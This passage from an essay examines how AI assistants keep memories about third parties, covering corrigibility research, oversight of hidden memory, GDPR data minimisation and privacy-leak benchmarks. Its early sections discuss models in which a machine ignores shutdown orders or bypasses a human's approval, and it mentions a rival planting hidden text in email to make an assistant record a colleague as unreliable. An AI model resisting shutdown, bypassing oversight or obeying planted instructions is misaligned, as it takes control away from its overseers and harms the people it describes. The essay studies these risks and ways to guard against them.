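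This objection is especially awkward for detailed models of people, because in designs that rely on uncertainty, a machine with a fuller model of people has less reason to listen to them. An assistant that is unsure what Ana wants has a reason to ask her, but it also has a reason to read her mail, and everything it learns there reduces the value of asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. Their model assumes that the human's decision is the only source of information about what the human wants. A machine with other sources might disable its off switch, consult those sources and then decide.

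Russell accepts that deference may fade and thinks this is harmless if the machine ends up with the right preferences, since nobody would then want to stop it. Fading deference is dangerous when the machine's designers have ruled out the person's true preferences in advance. If Harriet values paperclips at 12 cents and Robbie considers only values from 25 to 75 cents, Robbie will become certain that she values them at 25. Russell proposes giving every possible preference some probability, including preferences that nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky replies, in effect, that nobody knows how to write down such a starting point. The dispute is still open. An Alignment Forum post, *Fully updated deference is not a strong argument…*, defends uncertainty against this objection, but reports that almost none of the alignment researchers its author knew considered the approach promising.

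Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a simple programming error can make a machine ignore shutdown orders. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, an action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and there is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the machine value the bad outcome at +54. A machine with this error ignores an order to shut down because the order gives it no information that could change its decision. The bad outcome then happens 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the human could ever gain from the machine. Forcing the machine to obey shutdown orders makes it worth having again, but it will still take any route it can find that avoids the button.

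Ana's assistant would make a comparable error if it gave Ben's interests no weight and had no doubt about that. It would then not treat his complaint as evidence of a mistake. Carey proposes making shutdown depend on one small part that engineers can check, instead of on the machine having the right beliefs about everything. Others also try to do without uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Aran Nayebi that ranks a machine's objectives in strict order and provably meets criteria for corrigibility without requiring the machine to be uncertain about preferences. Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as a target that avoids having to specify everything people value. If approaches like these succeed, an assistant can accept correction without a detailed model of Ana, let alone Ben.

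### Secrecy and oversight

People also need to know when to correct a machine, and secrecy makes this harder. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the off-switch game to cases where each side knows something the other doesn't. In one example, a person wants to delete files and knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system. The AI knows only which system its code was written for. The four combinations of operating system and code version are equally likely, and stopping the code has a payoff of 0.

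| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the person's best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs old-system code without asking and waits only with new-system code, the average payoff is 1.75. So an AI can do better by bypassing a perfectly rational person even when it has exactly the same goals. If it could tell the person which code it had, the person would allow only the two good combinations, the average would rise to 2, and the AI would gain nothing by bypassing the person. Partial disclosure may not solve the problem, since Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the person more information made the AI defer less.

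A hidden page on Ben creates a similar gap, because Ana doesn't know about the guess behind the assistant's advice when she decides whether to choose Carla. Suppose the provider sealed the page so that nobody, including Ana, could read it. This would prevent readers from using the page to embarrass Ben, but it would also prevent auditors from discovering that the guess came from one remark, or that a rival had emailed Ana hidden text instructing the assistant to record Ben as unreliable. The provider could still switch the assistant off, but would have little evidence that this was necessary.

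| Arrangement | Who reads Ben's page | Faults it can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed storage | Nobody | None on the page | Errors and manipulation stay hidden |
| Sampled audits | Very rarely, a human auditor | Faults common to many pages | Rare faults escape |
| Inspection by another AI | Software, on every page | Rare faults too, if it recognises them | False alarms and shared blind spots |

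Auditors can find common faults by reading a small random sample of pages. If a share f of all pages has a fault, the chance of finding at least one example among n random pages is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For a fault on 1% of pages, reading 300 gives a 95% chance. If the provider held 50 million pages, the chance that those 300 would include Ben's would be about one in 170,000. But the same sample would have only a 0.03% chance of including a fault that affected one page in a million, so an audit would probably reveal widespread guessing about people's health but almost certainly miss an attack on Ben alone. Auditors could check whether the evidence supported the guess that Ben was depressed, but not whether he actually was, and even that check would require reading Ana's messages.

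Another AI could read every page, but with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would produce 500,000 mistaken warnings on 50 million pages. It might also share the assistant's blind spots and miss most of the misleading notes, as the small model did in Kwon's tests. A system that reads everyone's pages would also attract attackers, and people would need to be able to correct it too.

The most promising arrangement combines the methods. The inspecting AI would run inside the sealed storage and send out only answers to fixed questions, such as how many pages contain a health inference that no user stated. Human auditors would check those answers by reading a small random sample of pages. The provider could then learn that its assistant was diagnosing people's colleagues, and retrain it, without anyone singling out Ben's page. Because someone has to choose the questions in advance, the inspection could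 still miss a kind of manipulation that nobody anticipated.

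## Can a detailed model satisfy data minimisation?

The less a page holds about Ben, the less there is for auditors to inspect and attackers to steal. Article 5 of the EU's GDPR requires *data minimisation*, which means that personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. A provider must meet this duty even if it has a legal ground for keeping data on Ben and has told him so.

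Two related principles make the duty more definite. *Purpose limitation* requires a controller to collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to use them later in ways incompatible with those purposes. *Storage limitation* requires it to keep data in a form that identifies people for no longer than those purposes require. Ana mentioned Ben's lateness so that her assistant would move Thursday's meeting. Once the meeting has moved, the assistant no longer needs the remark. Keeping it for six months is hard to reconcile with storage limitation, and using it then to choose a project leader serves a different purpose.

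*Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) explains the three parts of the rule. "Adequate" can call for more data, because too little may give wrong or unfair results. "Relevant" excludes data that don't bear on the purpose, such as a shopper's date of birth when a shop recommends products. "Limited" restricts data to what is necessary. If a controller could get similarly good results with less personal data, the rest probably isn't necessary.

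### Why "being helpful" limits nothing

The data minimisation test only works if the purpose is narrow. Biega and colleagues note that general aims such as "improving user experience" are usually too vague for the law, and they question whether personalisation can count as a purpose. "Being a helpful assistant" is at least as vague. Any fact about Ben might help Ana one day, so that purpose doesn't exclude any data about him.

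The purpose "planning meals for Ana's guests", by contrast, justifies recording his nut allergy but not his lateness. A narrow purpose can also justify a lot of detail, so minimisation doesn't rule out a detailed model as such. If Ana looks after her mother, who has dementia, a file on her mother's medicines, doses, appointments and bad reactions could run to many pages, and every line might be necessary.

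Training a model to be helpful without limits is also risky. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a language model fine-tuned to be helpful may start sharing stored details where they don't belong, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

Defenders of fuller memories can return to their point that nobody knows in advance which details will matter. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) notes that a compact memory can leave out something whose value becomes clear only when a question arrives. *MemCredit* (2026) provides some evidence. It measures the value of a memory m in a situation s, when the agent already has the memories S, as:

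U(m; s, S) = V(s, S with m added) − V(s, S)

Here V is how well the agent is expected to do. Across the tests, this value had essentially no relation to how closely a memory's content matched the task. Memories added 0.176 on average when the agent was failing, but only 0.029 otherwise. These memories were about how to carry out simulated tasks, not about people, but the formula is still a fair statement of the legal test. For example, the allergy has a high value when the assistant is planning a dinner, while the guess about depression adds nothing when the assistant is moving a meeting.

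Forecasting what will be useful has some promise. *Leto* (2026) describes a system that decides what to store by predicting how useful it will be, and the system outperformed those it was compared with in three scenarios. But it learns from results, so it learns nothing about memories it never retrieves.

A better answer to the defenders is that harm is just as hard to foresee as usefulness. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. Later, the user comes across a public directory in which the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. Each item looks harmless when the system saves it, but together they reveal when and where the user is attending counselling. If Ana can justify keeping everything because she can't foresee what will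 be useful, the same reasoning about harm gives Ben a reason to want nothing kept. The law settles this in Ben's favour, at least on paper, because the controller has to specify its purpose when it collects the data.

### How much data an AI system can do without

Biega and colleagues tested minimisation on film recommendations, using data from about 2,500 people who had each rated at least 45 films. They turned the legal rule into a calculation of the smallest number of ratings per person that keeps the average loss of recommendation quality below a threshold, λ. The table shows the results when they kept a random selection of each person's ratings. The error is roughly the typical gap between the predicted and the actual rating, on a scale from 0.5 to 5. One recommendation method summarises each user in a few hidden factors, while the other looks for users with similar tastes.

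| Ratings kept per person | Average share withheld | Error, hidden factors | Error, similar users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.876 | 1.062 |
| 7 | 90% | 0.843 | 1.013 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.828 | 0.963 |
| All | 0% | 0.818 | 0.915 |

When the system used hidden factors, withholding 90% of the ratings raised the error by only 0.025. The error was easy to keep low because the three most common scores made up 61% of all ratings, so even a crude guess would be close. The system also had complete data on the other 70% of users. Accuracy fell much more than average for some individuals, and the researchers couldn't predict well who they would be. *What Data is Really Necessary?* (2025) argues, for a similar reason, that the necessary amount of data differs from user to user, and calls applying the legal rule to recommendations a largely unsolved problem.

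In this experiment, the people whose data was minimised also got the slightly worse recommendations. When Ana's assistant minimises its page on Ben, he gains privacy but she bears the loss of quality. If Ana or her provider chooses λ, they therefore have a strong incentive to set it to zero.

Research on language models has found that even more personal detail can be removed. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) marked the personal details in real messages to chatbots. Each detail could be kept, made vaguer (such as "a city in the U.S." for New York) or removed. They started with the most heavily stripped version of each message and restored details until the model's answer was as good as its answer to the original message. On open-ended requests, GPT-5 could answer as well with 85.7% of the details removed and only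 5.7% intact. For the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, only 19.3% could be removed and 69.7% had to stay intact.

Software put the missing details back into the answers before a judge compared them, so the experiment measures what the language model needs to read. If Ana asks for an email to Ben, the model can write it to an unnamed colleague, and her phone can fill in his name. The paper is about protecting users, but their messages can also name other people.

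Zhou and colleagues then asked the models to predict which details they would need. Most predictions kept too much, often making a detail vaguer when the model could have done without it. An assistant told to save "only what is necessary" about Ben would probably also keep too much. Most commercial assistants that Jarin and colleagues name don't minimise by default either, since all but Mistral's, of the seven with long-term memory, have it switched on by default.

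### Storing everything and holding some of it back

A provider could object that an assistant may store a great deal about Ben as long as it mentions only what the situation calls for. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can do this, using ten invented users with about 147 facts each, covering areas such as health, money, legal trouble and relationships. Each model wrote messages for each user in about 46 situations, such as a loan application or a visit to an emergency room. On average, about 7 facts were necessary per situation and 84 were clearly inappropriate. GPT-5 labelled the facts while simulating different privacy attitudes, and the researchers ignored facts on which those attitudes disagreed.

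A fact counted as leaked if a model revealed it in the wrong situation in any of five attempts at a task. In one message to an emergency room, for example, a model mentioned that the patient's employer was withholding a $3,500 bonus. The eight models leaked between 14.8% (GPT-4o) and 69.1% (Qwen-3 32B) of the facts. GPT-4o left out necessary facts too, including only 43.9% of them, the lowest share of any model.

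The measure is strict, but that is appropriate because a secret can't be taken back once it is revealed. Small risks also add up, so a 5% chance of revealing a fact in one attempt becomes about 23% over five. GPT-5's rate was 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% when it repeated each of the 40 tasks five times.

In another test, the researchers kept the number of necessary facts in GPT-5's memory the same and added more and more inappropriate ones. Leaks rose steadily, while the share of the necessary facts that GPT-5 included in its messages stayed flat. The extra facts added risk without benefit in those tasks, although a fact that is inappropriate for one task may be necessary for another.

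The models tested are old by now, and the benchmark is designed around users' privacy. It treats even a spouse's infidelity as an event in the user's own life. The problem looks no easier in offices, however. *CI-Work*, by Fu, Qin and colleagues, reports violation rates from 15.8% to 50.9% for assistants in simulated workplaces.

Newer models are much better at not stating secrets, but they still give them away. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, gave five recent models the memories of invented users. Each memory contained 27 ordinary statements and three records pointing to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or money trouble. The models then answered routine messages about hotels, travel and meals. A separate language model read only the reply and made up to three guesses about the writer. The researchers subtracted its success rate on replies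 written without the sensitive records, and left out tasks that really required acting on them. Across 950 combinations, a secret counted as exposed if any of five replies gave it away. These are the results when the instructions told the models not to overshare:

| Model | Secret stated outright | Secret guessed from the reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
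| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

Most of the clues came from models trying to be considerate. For a user with diabetes, a model might ask a hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. Ana's assistant could expose Ben in the same way by telling the team that he should have a light week with no early starts.

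Removing the name of the condition from the memory hardly helped. When GPT-6.1 Sol wrote with the original records, the reader's first guess at the secret was right in 21.0% of cases, compared with 20.6% when the name was removed. A bare statement such as "has type 1 diabetes" exposed less, at 14.0%, perhaps because it gave the model fewer details to act on. So a provider that deletes "may be depressed" but keeps a dozen observations about Ben's sleep, moods and cancelled lunches may have protected him very little. Huang and colleagues suggest removing sensitive memories before the assistant starts to write if the task doesn't need them, which applies minimisation to each use of the data instead of to its storage.

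### Disclosure according to relationship

An assistant could also decide what to reveal based on who is asking. *EP-Mem* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which users assign their contacts to levels of trust, with separate branches for work and private life, and link types of information to those levels. Exceptions can reveal a fact to one person or hide it from another. When a message arrives, the system finds the relevant memories, checks which ones the sender may know, and uses those to write an answer.

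The researchers tested EP-Mem on ten invented life stories, each covering seven to 18 months of chats, posts and notices in Chinese social settings. A language model given a whole story and simple instructions worked out exactly who could know something in 22% of 50 questions, compared with 68% for EP-Mem. When the model had to write answers for different people, 73.8% of its answers contained something the reader wasn't supposed to learn, compared with 18.0% for EP-Mem. In a small check on two of the CIMemories users, EP-Mem passed about 14 memories to the model per task instead of 145, and included more of the necessary facts than any other method. It still leaked 46.5% of the facts it should have withheld.

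The gain is large, but it protects Ana, the user, rather than Ben. Sun and colleagues hold that only the user can define these relationships and the permissions that follow from them. If Ana put "colleagues' health" on the level she shares with her whole team, the system would tell the team its guess about Ben and count this as correct. To protect Ben, the system would need at least one rule that Ana couldn't change, such as a ban on telling anyone else about his health. Controlling disclosure also doesn't reduce what the system keeps, so it doesn't help with storage limitation.

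### Whether more facts make Ben safer

Someone could still argue that a fuller page is fairer to Ben, and that "adequate" data must include whatever prevents a false conclusion. The point has some force. In the earlier example, lateness raised the probability that he is depressed from 8% to 21%. Suppose the assistant also knows that he has a newborn, and that new parents are late equally often whether or not they are depressed. His lateness is then no evidence of depression, and the probability falls back to 8%. (This ignores any effect of a baby on a parent's mood.)

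But the new fact supports further inferences. The assistant may conclude that Ben sleeps badly, will soon take leave and shouldn't travel, and it could recommend Carla for the project on those grounds instead. The number of combinations also grows quickly. A page with n facts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten facts and 1,225 for 50. Most pairs reveal nothing, but nobody can check them all.

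Yang and colleagues measured how often assistants disclose such combinations. They wrote 288 cases in which no single session reveals a sensitive fact about the user but the whole history does, then gave the assistant an ordinary task that didn't require that fact. With six memory systems, the assistant stated the complete secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, and in 22.9% when it had the full history. LangMem, the system that disclosed least, kept all three parts of the secret in only about 60% of trials. It also completed the fewest tasks of the six, so forgetting made the assistant less useful. The main tests used a small language model that completed few tasks with any system, and larger models may behave differently.

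Detail and data minimisation conflict less than this suggests. The assistant needs to know about the baby only to correct its estimate of Ben's mood, and it can move a meeting without estimating his mood at all.

### Four designs for Ana's assistant

A provider could apply all this in four ways, from keeping nothing to keeping everything. Each can run on the provider's computers or on Ana's phone, with or without a key that only she holds.

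| Design | What Ana can still do | What Ben risks | What on-device storage or encryption changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting record | Get advice about Ben whenever she supplies the facts | Ana forgets to mention his allergy | Little, unless the language model also runs on her phone |
| Stated facts only | Get reminders about his allergy and the school run | The page repeats Ana's one-sided remarks | The page becomes much like a private notebook |
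| Expiring guesses with evidence | Get a hint for a few days that he may be struggling | The guess affects a decision before it expires | Outsiders can't check that the guess really disappears |
| Full profile | Ask almost anything about him without explaining the background | Old guesses, new combinations and leaks in messages | The provider can't read or pool the pages |

Keeping no lasting record is the easiest way to satisfy storage limitation, if the provider also deletes the conversation. Ana loses convenience and, in the case of the allergy, some safety. Running the language model on her phone would keep even the conversation from the provider. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that models small enough to fit on a phone need to read far more personal detail to answer well, but that matters less if nothing leaves the phone.

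Keeping only stated facts would preserve the most clearly useful entries, but it would also allow "Ben is lazy" if Ana said so. The provider could also attach a purpose to each entry, so that "can't eat nuts" comes up only when the assistant plans food, and refuse entries whose only purpose is to describe Ben. It would then delete the entry about his lateness once the assistant had moved the meeting. The assistant could still guess at his mood during a conversation, but it would not use guesses from earlier conversations or keep new ones. This design comes closest to satisfying data minimisation while remaining useful, though a strict reading of the rules on health data would exclude most stated facts.

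If guesses are set to expire, the assistant has to delete each guess and its evidence together, or it will draw the same conclusion again the next day. It also has to limit renewals, because a guess meant to last a week could last for years if every new remark about lateness restarts the seven-day clock. The evidence helps Ana judge the guess, but it is more data about Ben, held to support a claim that no task has required. Even a guess that expires on time could influence Ana's choice of project leader if she makes it within the week.

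A full profile could pass the test for someone like Ana's mother, whose care depends on it. A full profile of a colleague would almost certainly fail, because a provider could justify most of its contents only by saying that they might be useful.

Storing the profile on Ana's phone would prevent one break-in at the provider from exposing millions of people, and it would stop the provider from combining her page on Ben with his other colleagues' pages. If the provider receives nothing, it may not count as processing Ben's data, and the duty to minimise might then apply to nobody. But encryption protects a page only in storage, because in ordinary designs the language model can use only unencrypted text. Encryption also can't stop the assistant from putting Ben's secrets into a message that Ana asks it to send.

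Some systems split the work between phone and cloud. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* keeps sensitive values apart from the searchable notes and releases them only with authorisation. In *MemPrivacy*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use software on the user's device to replace private details with labels, such as one for an email address, before anything reaches the cloud. The device then puts the details back into the answer. They report that memory systems lost at most 1.6% of their usefulness with this method. Their best model scored 86.0 out of 100 for finding private details in invented conversations, compared with 78.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so some details would still reach the cloud.

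Both designs aim to protect the user's secrets. The second would give Ben some protection, because the provider would see a label instead of his name. But Ana writes only that he looks tired, and the software might well pass that on as harmless. The model in the cloud could then infer that the unnamed colleague may be depressed, and Ana's phone would replace the label with Ben's name.
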